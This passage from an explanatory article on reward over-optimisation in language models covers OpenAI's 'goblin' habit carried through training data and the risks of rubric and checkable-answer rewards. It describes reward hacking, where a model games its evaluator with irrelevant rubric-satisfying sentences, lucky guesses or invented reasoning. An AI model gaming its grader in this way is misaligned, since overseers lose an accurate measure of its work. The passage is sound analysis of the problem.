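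OpenAI compared outputs that contained the words "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same training tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher. Training applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common in those responses, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses to prompts that didn't ask for it.

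OpenAI also found many examples with creature words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. OpenAI suggests that model-written responses containing the habit became training data, which made later models more likely to repeat it. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4. A habit learned from one reward can therefore remain after the run that used that reward, and stopping the next run earlier won't remove the habit if it is already in the starting data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5's training had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

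This case provides more direct evidence about the reward than the GPT-4o accounts do, because OpenAI compared the scores of outputs for the same tasks. But it is not evidence that quality peaked, because OpenAI did not publish a curve of user satisfaction during training, and an occasional goblin does little harm.

### Rubrics and checkable answers

Developers now also train models on mathematics and coding tasks where a program can check the answer. Qualities such as tone and helpfulness still need other rewards. In its 2025 account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI says that when choosing rewards it considers, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published behaviour guidelines and liked by users.

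A rubric is one way to score answers that a program cannot easily check. Developers write a list of criteria, such as "mentions the main risk" or "admits uncertainty", and another model judges how well each answer meets them. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) include rubric grading among the settings where a policy could exploit its evaluator. They argue that any reward reduces many qualities to a simple score, so a flawed evaluator might give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. With a rubric, an answer could satisfy "mentions the main risk" in a sentence that is irrelevant to the question.

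This is a plausible risk rather than a documented failure. OpenAI doesn't mention rubrics in its accounts of the GPT-4o update and the goblins. It also doesn't explain how it calculated the Nerdy reward in the goblin case, so that reward could have come from a learned reward model, a rubric or something else. These cases therefore can't show whether rubric rewards withstand long training better than ordinary reward models.

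Over-optimisation can still occur when answers are checkable if the check is incomplete. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward based only on the final answer doesn't measure how the model reached it, so training can reinforce lucky guesses and invented reasoning. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, for example, the reward used only two tests per problem, while the full set averaged 34 per problem.
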